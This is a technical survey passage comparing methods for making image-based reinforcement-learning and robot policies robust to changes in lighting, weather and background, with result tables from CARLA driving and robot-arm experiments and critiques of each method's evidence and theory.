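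Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. The definition is recursive because it depends on which later states are bisimilar. In a block MDP, it can apply directly to images. A noon image of a car half a metre left of the centre is bisimilar to a dusk image of the car in the same position, because any sequence of actions would earn the same rewards from both.

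Exact equivalence is too strict for continuous quantities, since the smallest difference in reward breaks it. The bisimulation metric replaces it with a distance:

d(i, j) = max over actions a of [(1 − c) |r_i − r_j| + c W(P_i, P_j)].

Here r_i is the reward for action a in state i, P_i is the distribution of the next state, and c is a number between 0 and 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability between two states takes more work the further apart they are under d.

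DBC trains the encoder so that ordinary distances between representations equal bisimulation distances. Its loss for a pair of images i and j is

(‖z_i − z_j‖ − |r_i − r_j| − γW(P̂_i, P̂_j))²,

where ‖z_i − z_j‖ adds up the absolute differences between the two vectors, and P̂ is a learned model's prediction of the next representation. At each step, the current policy acts once and stores the result. The method then draws a batch of stored images, pairs each with another image chosen at random from the batch, and updates the policy, the encoder and the prediction model in turn.

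The loss uses only the actions that the policy took, whereas the definition takes a maximum over all actions, which would take too much computation with images. In the lane example, the best policy steers right from the left-hand position and left from the right-hand position. Both cars earn 0 and then reach the centre, so the loss sets their distance at 0, although they need opposite actions. The definition gives them a distance above 0, because steering right brings one car to the centre and takes the other further out.

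Zhang and colleagues write that the closer two states are under their metric, the more likely they are to share the same best actions, but the two off-centre positions are close and have different best actions. DBC may still encode them differently in practice, because its stored data include exploratory actions and its encoder also learns from the critic, which has to predict that steering right is good in one position and bad in the other.

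### DBC on a simulated highway

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on a figure-of-eight highway in CARLA with 20 other vehicles. The car had five cameras with a combined view of 300 degrees. Its task was to drive as far as possible within 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds. It earned reward for each metre of progress and was penalised for collisions and steering. They compared DBC with DeepMDP, an earlier method that predicts the reward and the next representation, and SAC, a standard reinforcement learning method with no extra term for the representation. The results are averages over 100 episodes.

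| Measure | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |

DBC drove furthest, but DeepMDP had less severe crashes. All three policies drove poorly by the standards of the CARLA benchmarks. It is also unclear what "success" means, because the paper labels it "100m", yet all three policies averaged more than 100 metres and none succeeded on more than 24% of its drives.

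According to the paper's summary, the method "learns invariance to clouds, weather, and time of day". The evidence is a two-dimensional map of the representations, in which images of similar traffic situations lie close together even when the clouds and sun positions differ. The paper shows that DBC can learn to drive while clouds and sun position change, but it gives no driving score for weather absent from training.

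Zhang and colleagues tested generalisation to new backgrounds. They trained a simulated walker in front of moving coloured circles, and it still performed well in front of natural video.

### When rewards say too little

DBC depends on rewards to tell states apart, so it can fail when rewards are rare. Suppose a car earns a reward only on reaching its destination. Until it first arrives, every reward is 0. An encoder could then turn every image into the same vector, losing the lane and the traffic along with the lighting, and still meet DBC's training objective perfectly. The distance between any two representations would be 0, and so would the differences in their rewards and predicted next representations.

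After the first arrival, the loss starts to separate states, but only slightly when the reward is far off. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhang and colleagues used, a state that leads to a reward of 1 after 500 steps and one that never leads to a reward should be only about 0.007 (0.99⁵⁰⁰) apart. An encoder can easily miss such a small difference. The highway task avoided this problem by rewarding every metre.

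Han and colleagues note that bisimulation methods usually need frequent rewards that are the same in every condition. In their robot-arm tests, they gave DBC such a reward, the exact distance to the goal, and it still did worse than plain Skew-Fit on all four tasks. They attribute this to bisimulation metrics being specific to one task. A robot that has to reach many goals needs a different grouping of states for each.

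In *Learning Task-relevant Representations for Generalization via Characteristic Functions of Reward Sequence Distributions*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) object instead that a model that learns to predict the next image may bring the background back into the representation, because that image depends on how the background changes as well as on what the robot does. Their method, CRESP, predicts only the distribution of the next five rewards for a given sequence of actions.

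The methods were trained on two video backgrounds and tested on 30 new ones. The table gives the average score over six tasks, out of 1,000, calculated from the published results. In a second test, the robot's colour drifted at random, faster than in training. DrQ is a version of SAC that also trains on randomly shifted copies of each image. MISA, the method from *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, builds on causal inference.

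| Method | New backgrounds | New colour changes |
|---|---|---|
| CRESP | 653 | 535 |
| DrQ | 562 | 328 |
| MISA | 280 | 125 |
| SAC | 169 | 111 |
| DBC | 157 | 142 |

DBC did no better than SAC on new backgrounds. This comparison comes from a team that developed a competing method, but Li and colleagues also could not get good results with DBC on some of the control tasks, even after adding random crops of the training images.

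The evidence for Yang and colleagues' explanation is mixed. On the pole-balancing task, representations trained to predict both rewards and the next representation usually scored lower than those trained to predict rewards alone. But when they measured how much information about the background each kind of representation contained, the amounts were almost the same. The added prediction seems to have reduced the information about the robot rather than let in more of the background.

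Predicting only five rewards also weakens the theoretical guarantee. Yang and colleagues prove that their representation lowers the best attainable value by at most 2γᵀr̄/(1 − γ), where T is the number of rewards predicted and r̄ is an upper limit on their size. In the lane example, with γ = 0.9, T = 5 and r̄ = 1, this limit is 11.8, which is more than the highest possible value of 10, so it guarantees nothing.

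### Limiting what the image can add

Zhu and colleagues designed RePo to keep information about rewards while limiting how much the representation takes from each image. The method makes two guesses about the next representation. The first, the prior q, uses only the previous representation and the action. The second, the posterior p, also uses the new image. Training maximises

expected sum of log-probabilities of the observed rewards − β(expected sum of KL(p ‖ q) − ε),

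where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how much the image changed the guess. The number ε is the amount of change allowed, and training adjusts β to enforce it. A television in the background changes the posterior in every frame, because nobody can predict the next shot. Storing the picture on its screen is therefore expensive and doesn't help to predict the reward, so the encoder learns to leave it out.

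Zhu and colleagues tested RePo in a furnished room, where a small wheeled robot had to reach a goal past two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps of training, RePo succeeded 62.5% of the time. Dreamer, a method that learns by reconstructing its images, never succeeded. RePo also learned faster than the other methods tested on six control tasks with video backgrounds.

Steady light is a harder case for this loss than television. Once the representation has recorded that it is dusk, the next frame is almost certain to show dusk too, so the new image adds almost nothing to the prediction and the penalty is close to zero. Recording which of two equally likely kinds of light is present adds a penalty of at most ln 2, or 0.69, once per run, which is about 0.001 per step over 500 steps. Zhu and colleagues argue that irrelevant variations are unpredictable, which is true of television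 but not of a sunset. The loss therefore puts little pressure on the encoder to discard information about the light, although it doesn't favour keeping that information either.

Their remedy for large changes of scene, adapting the encoder in the new environment, includes a way to avoid the braking problem. It weights the training data unevenly instead of matching the new features to the training features exactly. In the braking example, matching day frames to night frames would mean counting each frame that calls for braking 0.25 times and every other frame 1.5 times, which lowers the share of braking frames from 40% to 10%.

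Free weights make it easier for the encoder to meet its training objective trivially by mapping everything to one point. Zhu and colleagues therefore also record ten runs with the same actions in both environments and train the encoder to match the paired images, much as in aligned sampling. In three control tasks, policies trained on still backgrounds then recovered nearly their full performance on video backgrounds within 50,000 steps.

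They also object that bisimulation need not discard anything, because even an encoder that copies the image unchanged would satisfy it. That is too strong a criticism of DBC's loss. A noon picture and a dusk picture of the same state have a bisimulation distance of 0 but different pixels, so copying the image would produce a large error. A partly trained encoder may still keep much irrelevant detail, though.

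### Looking for relationships that hold in every condition

A method can also use the differences between conditions to find out which features to trust. Invariant causal prediction, a technique from statistics, starts with a list of measured variables and a quantity to predict. It tests whether each subset's relationship with that quantity stays the same in every condition, and keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. Under its assumptions, these variables are direct causes of the quantity.

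*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* applies this idea to rewards. If a car's reward depends on its position in the lane, the method keeps the position. It also keeps the car's speed and direction, because they affect the next position, and continues until it has all the causes of future rewards. It leaves out the brightness of the road because that is not one of the causes. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem from that paper showing that the variables the method keeps carry the same information as the groups in a bisimulation. The two methods therefore aim at the same representation, but invariant causal prediction needs data labelled by condition.

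The subset test works only on a short list of variables that someone has already separated. Ten variables already have 1,024 subsets, and pixels can't serve as the variables because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. For images, the paper uses a neural network to learn the variables and draws on a second technique, invariant risk minimisation. According to Li and colleagues, the paper showed generalisation on reinforcement learning tasks with few variables and on imitation from images.

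*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced the second technique, which is to learn a representation for which the same final layer is best in every training condition. The practical version adds a penalty to the error R_e in each condition e, equal to the square of the slope of R_e with respect to the scale of the final layer's output. If the slope is zero in every condition, no other scale would lower the error in any of them.

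The barrier's shadow shows how this works and where it can fail. Suppose the lane marking is worn, so its reading is x1 = s + n, where s is the car's distance from the centre and n is random noise with the same variance as s. The shadow's reading, x2, has no noise, but it equals s at noon, s/2 in haze and −s at sunset. The policy estimates s as w1x1 + w2x2 and steers back by that amount. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimate, on a scale where always guessing 0 would score 1.

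| Rule trained at noon and in haze | w1 (marking) | w2 (shadow) | Noon | Haze | Sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average error | 0.09 | 1.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 4.0 |
| Smallest equal error in both | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| Invariant, with the shadow | −0.40 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 6.9 |
| Invariant, marking only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training relies on the shadow and steers the car badly wrong at sunset. Invariant risk minimisation rejects a rule based on the shadow alone, because its best weight is 1 at noon and 2 in haze. It accepts a rule based on the marking alone, because the best weight is 0.5 in both conditions. But it also accepts the combination in the third row, whose best scale is the same at noon and in haze. This combination has the same average error as the marking alone, 0.5, but fails worse than any other rule at sunset. With only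 two training conditions, the method provides no basis for choosing between these two rules.

A third condition solves the problem. On an overcast day the shadow disappears, and the combination becomes −0.4x1, which steers the car the wrong way. Only the marking rule and the useless rule that always guesses 0 then pass. But in both training conditions the marking rule's error is several times that of the first two rules, so a developer who tests only in familiar light would probably reject it.

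*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that the need for many training conditions is a general weakness of the method. In the paper's linear model of classification, the method can rely on misleading features when the number of training conditions is no greater than the number of those features. For non-linear encoders, the paper constructs a solution that nearly satisfies the method's requirement in training, yet behaves like an ordinarily trained model in conditions that differ enough from the training ones. A camera image may contain hundreds of features that vary with the light, while the CARLA benchmarks provide four kinds of weather for training.

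Some of the same researchers partly addressed this problem in *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and co-authors, 2021), which describes a different algorithm for a similar model. The number of conditions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of misleading features, but the proof still depends on a simplified model of how the data arise, which camera images may not fit.

Dupuis and colleagues use a simpler rule, which penalises differences in error between conditions. Their method, VIBR, needs several views of each state, which a simulator can produce. It estimates future reward from one view and compares the estimate with a target computed from another view of the same state. The loss is the average squared difference over all pairs of views, plus β times the variance between pairs. Dupuis and colleagues report the best results at the time on the Distracting Control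 Suite, a version of the control tasks with changed backgrounds, colours and camera positions.

Equal errors don't guarantee the right features either. In the second row of the table, the policy has the same low error at noon and in haze but still depends on the shadow. Also, if dusk hides part of the road, some extra error at dusk is unavoidable, and a strong penalty can equalise the errors by making the policy worse at noon.

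### Most tests changed the background

The table lists what the experiments changed between training and testing.

| Method | Changes in the test | New weather or light? |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial, Li and colleagues | Still and video backgrounds | No |
| Domain-adversarial, Oxford to CARLA | Real to simulated images, rain, sunset, fog | Yes |
| Aligned sampling, Han and colleagues | Backgrounds, desk surfaces, objects | No |
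| DBC, Zhang and colleagues | Video backgrounds | Changing sky in CARLA, but no score for new weather |
| RePo, Zhu and colleagues | Video backgrounds | No |
| MISA and CRESP, Yang and colleagues | Video backgrounds, colour of the robot | No |
| VIBR, Dupuis and colleagues | Backgrounds, colours, camera position | No |

Only the Oxford experiment measured driving in new weather. All of these results date from 2023 or earlier, and most come from small networks trained from scratch on simple simulated robots.

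A new background is also an easier change than new light, because it leaves the pixels that show the robot unchanged and an encoder can succeed by ignoring the rest of the image. A sunset changes the lane markings, the other cars and the road surface as well as the sky. The closest comparison in the control tasks is Yang and colleagues' test with a robot that changes colour. All five methods scored lower on that test than on new backgrounds, and DrQ's average fell from 562 to 328. The two tests may differ in difficulty for other reasons, but a good score on new backgrounds is weak evidence that a policy will cope when important objects change colour.

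## Varied training data, pretrained vision and image conversion

Developers can also make a policy less sensitive to weather and light without adding an invariance term to the loss. They can vary the training images, start from a vision network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, or convert each new image into a form the policy can handle.

### More conditions in the training data

The most direct remedy is to record demonstrations under more kinds of light, but the number needed rises quickly. *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a skilled operator must repeat a task about 200 times to teach a robot one skill reliably in a fixed setting. Covering six more kinds of light in the same way would bring the total to 1,400 demonstrations.

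Varied training data is easier to produce in a simulator. In domain randomisation, the simulator uses new colours, textures or lights for each run, as in the drone-racing experiments. Image augmentation is easier still, because it alters existing images by cropping, recolouring or partly covering them.

Both methods help only if they vary the misleading feature more than the useful one. In the barrier-shadow example, randomly changing the shadow's strength would teach the policy to ignore the shadow, even with no sunset frames in the training data. But if the lane marking were disturbed just as much, training would no longer favour the marking over the shadow.

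Strong augmentation also makes reinforcement learning unstable. The policy has to learn by trial and error which actions are good while also learning to handle images that keep changing, and it may learn neither well.

### An expert in clear weather and a student with distorted images

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SECANT*, deal with this by splitting the training into two stages.

1. An expert policy π_e learns by reinforcement learning, with random crops as the only distortion.
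2. The expert drives, and the method stores the images.
3. For each stored image o, the student policy π_s receives a heavily distorted copy f(o), while the expert receives the original. Training changes the student's weights to reduce ‖π_s(f(o)) − π_e(o)‖, the difference between their actions.
4. The student drives for one step, its new image joins the collection, and step 3 repeats.

Step 4 follows DAgger, an algorithm by Ross and colleagues that records what the expert would do in the situations the learner's own actions lead to. This limits how much small errors compound.

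The distortions include coloured patches, random filters that change the image's colours, and blends in which an unrelated photograph makes up 40% to 80% of the picture. Training in a single stage with strong distortion gave poor results in both training and test conditions. An expert trained with strong distortion was also a poor teacher, because a student rarely does better than the policy it copies.

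In CARLA, the policies trained only at clear noon, whereas the 2017 benchmark had four kinds of training weather. They drove for up to 1,000 steps on the same highway as in the DBC tests, but with 60 moving vehicles or pedestrians. The table shows the average distance in metres before a collision, over five training runs.

| Weather | Crops only | Domain randomisation | Random recolouring | SECANT |
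|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon (training) | 684 | 486 | 648 | 596 |
| Wet, cloudy noon | 283 | 595 | 557 | 629 |
| Hard rain at noon | 235 | 341 | 458 | 541 |
| Wet sunset | 26 | 9 | 284 | 397 |
| Soft rain at sunset | 38 | 25 | 251 | 435 |
| Moderate rain at sunset | 37 | 24 | 233 | 470 |

The first column shows the training method used for SECANT's expert. A policy trained this way drives only 26 metres at a wet sunset, while a student that copies its noon actions drives 397 metres. At clear noon, the student drives somewhat less far than the expert.

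Domain randomisation did well on a wet noon but failed almost completely at sunset. Fan and colleagues deliberately made its training range narrower than the range of test conditions, so the failure reflects what was left out of training, not a limit of the method. Two rival methods trained their representation with an extra loss, which required the network to infer the action from successive images. They drove only 25 to 42 metres in the three sunset tests, so the extra loss did little when all the training images came from clear noon.

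Fan and colleagues compared SECANT with the best earlier method in each of five kinds of weather, and report that it drove 47.7% farther when the five percentages are averaged. Measured by total distance, the advantage is about 36%.

SECANT has no separate invariance term, but step 3 trains the student to give the same action for an image and all its distorted copies. This amounts to the output invariance that Dupuis and colleagues favour, but with artificial distortions instead of real conditions.

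### SCPL's losses at sunset

Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) found another way to use distorted images without destabilising reinforcement learning. Their method, SVEA, trains the network that estimates future reward on original and distorted images, with the same target value for both. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, build on this idea with a method called SCPL, which adds three things:

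- The method finds the pixels that most affect the value estimate, blacks out the rest and trains the network to give the same estimate for the masked image.
- A second network predicts the reward and the next representation from both original and distorted images.
- A penalty on the KL divergence between the action probabilities for an image and its distorted copy encourages the policy to act the same way on both.

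The last of these is an explicit invariance objective, so SCPL combines augmentation with the approach it might be expected to replace.

Sun and colleagues also trained at clear noon on CARLA's highway. Their table gives average distances over three training runs and, for SCPL, the spread after each figure. SGQN is an earlier method that uses the same kind of pixel masks.

| Weather | Plain reinforcement learning | SVEA | SGQN | SCPL |
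|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon (training) | 472 | 297 | 614 | 643 ± 87 |
| Wet noon | 468 | 353 | 473 | 564 ± 123 |
| Hard rain at noon | 306 | 268 | 406 | 442 ± 199 |
| Wet sunset | 23 | 125 | 39 | 271 ± 28 |
| Soft rain at sunset | 45 | 22 | 59 | 243 ± 29 |
| Moderate rain at sunset | 44 | 42 | 63 | 242 ± 11 |

SCPL's distance falls by 201 metres in hard rain at noon. If the spreads are standard deviations across the three training runs, that fall could be due to chance. The falls of about 400 metres in the two rainy sunset tests are far too large to be due to chance.

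Comparing wet noon with wet sunset nearly isolates the effect of lighting. The policy trained with plain reinforcement learning drove 468 metres at noon and 23 at sunset, while SCPL's distance fell by about half. A low sun hurt these policies' performance much more than a wet road or heavy rain did. One possible reason is that random overlays and colour changes don't produce long shadows or glare on the road.

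SVEA drove slightly less far on average than plain reinforcement learning in new weather, and much less far at clear noon. But on the control tasks with the hardest video backgrounds, it scored 467 out of 1,000, while plain reinforcement learning scored 145. The overlays look more like a changing background than a sunset.

SCPL (2025) drove 69% farther in new weather than the best method in its comparison, but that comparison leaves out SECANT (2021). SECANT's reported distances in the three sunset tests average 73% of its distance at clear noon, while SCPL's average 39%. The two papers' distances aren't directly comparable, because plain reinforcement learning drove 282 metres in SECANT's training weather and 472 in SCPL's. Still, SCPL is not a clear improvement on SECANT.

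Sun and colleagues justify the penalty on inconsistent actions with a theorem that the loss of expected reward is at most 2εγα²/(1 − γ)². Here α is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities on training and test images of the same state, ε is the largest advantage (how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour), and γ is the discount factor.

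The α² in this formula is a mistake. Suppose there is one state, a good action earns 1, a bad one earns 0, and γ is 0.9. A policy that picks the good action 50% of the time in training and 49% in the test earns 5 and 4.9 respectively, a loss of 0.1. Here ε is 0.5 and α is 0.01, so the formula limits the loss to 0.009. An older result by Kakade and Langford leads to a limit of 2αε/(1 − γ), which is exactly 0.1 here. So consistent actions do protect the reward, as the paper argues. But the guarantee holds only if actions stay consistent in the test weather, and training enforces this only for distorted images of clear noon.

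### Relighting real demonstrations

Augmentation can be more realistic if it follows the physics of light. Jin and colleagues estimate the shape, colour, roughness and metallic shine of each visible surface in the first image of a recorded demonstration. They then compute how those surfaces would look under chosen lighting, described by an environment map of how much light arrives from each direction. A video-generating network applies the new lighting to the rest of the recording, and the recorded actions stay the same.

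They tested this on a real robot arm with two tasks, putting a plastic pear on a plate and fitting a square nut onto a peg. Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations under white light. For the relit version, they added copies of ten of these demonstrations, each under six new lights, for a total of 260. The table shows how many of 20 attempts succeeded.

| Light | Pear, crops only | Pear, relit | Nut, crops only | Nut, relit |
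|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original white | 12 | not reported | 17 | not reported |
| Side lamp with strong shadows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Blue light on part of the scene | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Dim | 10 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| Red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Relighting raised the share of completed tasks from 9% to 20%. The paper's reported gain of 38.75 percentage points also counts attempts that only reached the object. Under the coloured lamps, policies trained with relighting reached the object in 60% to 100% of attempts, but the gripper often hovered above it without picking it up. Policies trained with colour jitter, a standard augmentation that randomly shifts brightness and colour, completed only 5% of the tasks, fewer than those trained with cropping alone.

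The environment maps represented the six test lights, so the experimenters knew the new conditions in advance. The maps matched the lights poorly, though, because at only 32 × 16 pixels they blurred the strong side light into a more even glow and weakened its shadows. Jin and colleagues say they aimed to prepare policies for particular lights, not to make them work in any light.

Relighting takes about ten minutes per demonstration to estimate the surfaces, then 20 seconds for each new version. In a test under red light, 100 relit demonstrations brought no clear improvement over ten, although each result came from only ten attempts. Better environment maps may therefore help more than additional relit recordings.

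### Vision networks trained on large image collections

A policy can also start with an encoder pretrained on far more images than a robot could record. CLIP learned to match photographs with their captions. A caption such as "a red car on a street" often stays the same at dusk, so an encoder can learn to recognise the car in many kinds of light. DINO learned to produce similar outputs for differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same picture, so its training is another form of augmentation.

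Pretraining on images and captions doesn't guarantee features suitable for control. A caption stays the same when the light changes, but it also stays the same when the car moves half a metre, and the policy may then need to steer differently. An encoder trained only to recognise objects could discard the car's position along with the lighting.

Pretrained features clearly helped in the VISTA driving tests, but results from recent robot studies are less consistent. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) compared pretrained encoders in four simulated settings and found no single best one. CLIP and DINOv2 did poorly in Metaworld, a simulator whose images don't look like photographs, while encoders trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, were more stable.

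Another encoder, R3M, did well in a simulator designed to resemble real rooms. The paper attributes this to pretraining on images of real robots, but R3M was pretrained on first-person videos of people. The comparison shows how much the choice of encoder depends on the task and the images, but it didn't test changes of light, so it doesn't show which encoder would work best at dusk.

A policy's performance also depends on the form of the image features it receives. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) compared seven pretrained encoders on simulated and real robots, and the simulated tests included new lighting. Some of the encoders can produce either one summary of the whole image or a separate vector for each small region. Policies did better with the separate vectors in both familiar and new conditions, probably because these preserve more detail about where things are.

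*VO-DP* (2025) gives more direct support, because the light itself changed in its experiments. Its policy uses features from pretrained vision models and learned to handle cubes from camera images alone. The experimenters then varied the light with a flashlight and report that the policy remained robust to changes in colour and brightness and to moving light. However, they were testing their own method on a simple object.

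Broad pretraining has not removed larger robot models' sensitivity to lighting. The pretrained policy π0.5 did as well in Cowling's dim room as in normal light, but *Thinking VLA* reports that coloured lamps notably lowered every tested policy's success on two tasks that required picking out particular blocks.

Some of this loss may come from the later training on robot demonstrations, which can tie useful features to the lighting in those demonstrations. Freezing the encoder keeps its features fixed, but the part of the network that chooses actions can still learn to rely on a feature that changes with the light. The car that braked for reflections had a frozen encoder, though that encoder had been trained on only four kinds of weather. Freezing therefore helps only if the original features are already stable under the new light.

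### Translating rain into sunshine

A developer can change the policy's input instead of the policy itself. An image translator is a network that redraws a picture from one condition in the style of another. A policy trained in sunshine could then receive a sunny version of each rainy image.

Tai, Yun and colleagues tested image conversion in the CARLA driving simulator in *Visual-based Autonomous Driving Deployment from a Stochastic and Uncertainty-aware Perspective* (2019). Their policies learned to imitate driving in three conditions (daytime, after rain and clear sunset), then drove among traffic and pedestrians in heavy daytime rain. Their translator splits each rainy image into a grid that describes its content and eight numbers that describe its style. It then combines the content with the style of each training condition to produce three versions of the scene.

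The policy outputs an action and estimates its uncertainty for each version, and the car carries out the action with the lowest uncertainty. For an action with error e and estimated standard deviation σ, the training loss is e²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ². A larger σ reduces the penalty for an error but increases the second term, which discourages the network from predicting high uncertainty everywhere.

| Policy | Images in hard rain | Success rate |
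|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | Untranslated | 0% |
| Ordinary imitation | One translation by CycleGAN | 34.7% |
| With uncertainty | Untranslated | 14.7% |
| With uncertainty | One translation by CycleGAN | 44.0% |
| With uncertainty | Three translations, most certain action | 60.0% |

Translation clearly helped both policies. The policies themselves are harder to compare, because Tai and colleagues took the first two results from an earlier paper and gave their own, more cautious policy extra time to finish. Both translators had trained on pictures of hard rain, so this was adaptation to a known condition. The method did not require matching pictures of the same scene in both kinds of weather.

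### How a translator can erase or invent an obstacle

Most translators of this kind are trained against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish translated pictures from real ones. The translator succeeds when its pictures are statistically indistinguishable from those in the target collection. As with domain-adversarial features, this causes problems when the two collections contain different situations.

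Suppose that 10% of rainy images but 40% of sunny ones show a pedestrian, because fewer people go out in the rain. To match the sunny collection exactly, the translator would have to add a pedestrian to a third of the empty rainy streets. If the proportions were reversed, it would have to erase the pedestrians from three-quarters of the rainy images that show them.

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed this effect with brain scans in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. Translation removed tumours from the scans when the target collection contained only healthy brains, and added them when it contained only scans with tumours.

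CycleGAN, a widely used translator, translates each picture back and penalises any difference from the original, which makes it harder to erase a pedestrian completely. But Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found that CycleGAN could store the details needed for the return translation in a pattern that people can barely see. It could therefore hide a pedestrian from the driving policy and still restore the original picture.

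Choosing the most certain action doesn't reliably prevent this. Tai and colleagues show that when the same image appears many times in training with different recorded actions, the best estimate of σ² is the average squared error, so it measures disagreement in the driving data. If the translator erases a pedestrian, the street looks like an ordinary empty one, for which the recorded actions agree and σ is small. In one of the paper's examples, a translated picture led to almost no steering towards a car ahead, and the method correctly chose the action from another version. If the car had been missing from all three versions, the method would have had no good one to choose.

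### Using words to guide the conversion

An image translator can fail in weather that its training didn't include. *Prompt-based Visual Alignment for Zero-shot Policy Transfer* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by using CLIP to check the content and style of the converted image. The method first learns a description of each image, made of vectors that CLIP processes like words. Some vectors describe the driving task, some the weather and some the individual image. A second network then converts the image to match the same description with the weather replaced.

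One further loss compares small patches of the converted picture with the description, and another compares the visual details of the picture before and after conversion. The converter needed only 100 images in total from clear noon and hard rain, while the other methods used 10,000 from each kind of weather. All the policies then trained at clear noon. The table shows the total reward in CARLA for this method and three others. AdaIN is another image translator, and LUSR learns a representation that separates the scene from the weather.

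| Weather | CycleGAN | AdaIN | LUSR | Prompt-based alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1,982 | 1,830 | 1,997 | 2,005 |
| Hard rain at noon | 1,529 | 286 | 776 | 1,826 |
| Clear sunset (new) | 277 | 500 | 2,079 | 2,178 |
| Wet, cloudy sunset (new) | 637 | 102 | 583 | 1,776 |
| Soft rain at sunset (new) | 657 | 245 | 534 | 1,789 |

CycleGAN worked in the rain it had trained on but failed in new weather, so the translator now had to generalise instead of the policy. Prompt-based alignment kept most of its reward in every condition. CLIP had probably trained on many photographs of sunsets, which would explain how a converter trained on so few images could handle them.

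When Gao and colleagues removed the loss that preserves visual details, the reward in hard rain fell from 1,826 to 148. A picture can match a description such as "driving on a clear day" without showing the lane markings in the right place, so matching the text alone is not enough for steering.

The main comparison does not show how much results varied between training runs. A second comparison, where the rival methods also had only 100 images, appears to contain copying errors, because AdaIN's two scores are identical to two scores elsewhere in the paper for prompt-based alignment without the patch loss. The evidence for the method's advantage with little data is therefore weaker than the evidence that it worked in the three new kinds of weather.

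### Passing only the objects' outlines to the controller

A translated picture still contains colours and shadows that the policy may wrongly rely on. A stricter conversion keeps only a mask, which marks the pixels belonging to each object or type of surface. If the masks are identical at noon and dusk, a controller that receives only the mask must act the same way at both times.

*VLBiMan* (Zhou and Jia, 2025) uses this approach for a robot with two arms and a stereo camera. A person demonstrates a task once, such as pouring water from a bottle into a mug. In a new scene, pretrained vision models segment the bottle and the mug. The system computes how far each object has moved and, where necessary, how far it has turned. It adjusts the movements before each grasp and reuses the recorded movements that follow.

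Zhou and Jia report that the system is robust to changes in lighting and attribute this to the vision models that produce the masks. Their main tests varied the objects and positions, not the lighting. When the objects were left undisturbed, the system completed 85% of attempts at six tasks with familiar objects in new positions, and 78% with new objects of the same kind.

When the experimenters also moved new objects during the attempts, the success rate was 59%. Replacing the vision models with an older pair lowered it to 36%. The controller was the same in both cases, so its success depends heavily on the quality of the masks, and it will still act wrongly if a change of light spoils them.

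A missing mask has the same effect as an erased obstacle. Masks also discard anything the designer didn't include, such as a car's brake lights or a wet patch on the road. The controller can't use that information, even if the camera recorded it clearly.

### What each method needs

The methods make different demands on data, computing time and knowledge of the new condition.

| Method | Training data beyond the usual images | Extra work for each decision | Needs examples or measurements of the new light? |
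|---|---|---|---|
| SECANT | Unrelated photographs for the distortions | None | No |
| SCPL | Distorted copies | None | No |
| Physical relighting | Ten demonstrations, each relit six ways | None | Yes, an environment map |
| Pretrained features | None for the new condition | Depends on the encoder | No |
| Translation, Tai and colleagues | Unpaired images of the new weather | One translation and action per style | Yes |
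| Prompt-based alignment | 100 images from two kinds of weather | One conversion | No |
| Masks in VLBiMan | None beyond one demonstration | Finding each object | No |

Augmentation and relighting happen before deployment, so the final policy can run as quickly as an ordinary one. SECANT was 65 times faster on a standard processor than a rival method that keeps training its network while driving. Large pretrained encoders can be too slow for a moving car, as BLIP-2 was in the VISTA tests. A robot arm that waits for its cameras between movements has more time to run them.

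A "no" in the last column means only that the developer doesn't supply examples. A pretrained encoder may have been trained on thousands of photographs of dusk, so its results at dusk don't show how it would perform in lighting missing from its pretraining data.

### Does ordinary training already do enough?

The strongest challenge to invariance objectives comes from image classification. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared methods designed for new domains with ordinary training, which reduces the average error over the images from all the training domains combined. The domains might be photographs, sketches and paintings of the same kinds of object. They gave every method the same network and the same opportunity for tuning. Over seven collections of images, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point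 on average.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also showed how much depends on choosing the final version of a network, and they argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for making this choice. A developer who picks the version that does best in the new domain has used information that would be unavailable in a real deployment.

The study's ordinary training was already fairly strong, since on the photographic collections it started with a network pretrained on ImageNet and used random crops and colour changes. The results therefore suggest that an invariance objective adds little to pretraining and augmentation combined, but they don't show that a plain network trained from scratch would do as well.

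Later results were more mixed. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) reported consistent gains over ordinary training in the same test with a new invariance objective, which matches how the gradients vary within each domain. *SWAD* (Cha and colleagues, 2021) also improved on ordinary training, but by averaging the network's weights over the course of training, with no invariance objective. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles and colleagues, 2021) found that pretraining and augmentation often brought large gains, but that the best method depended on the dataset and the type of shift.

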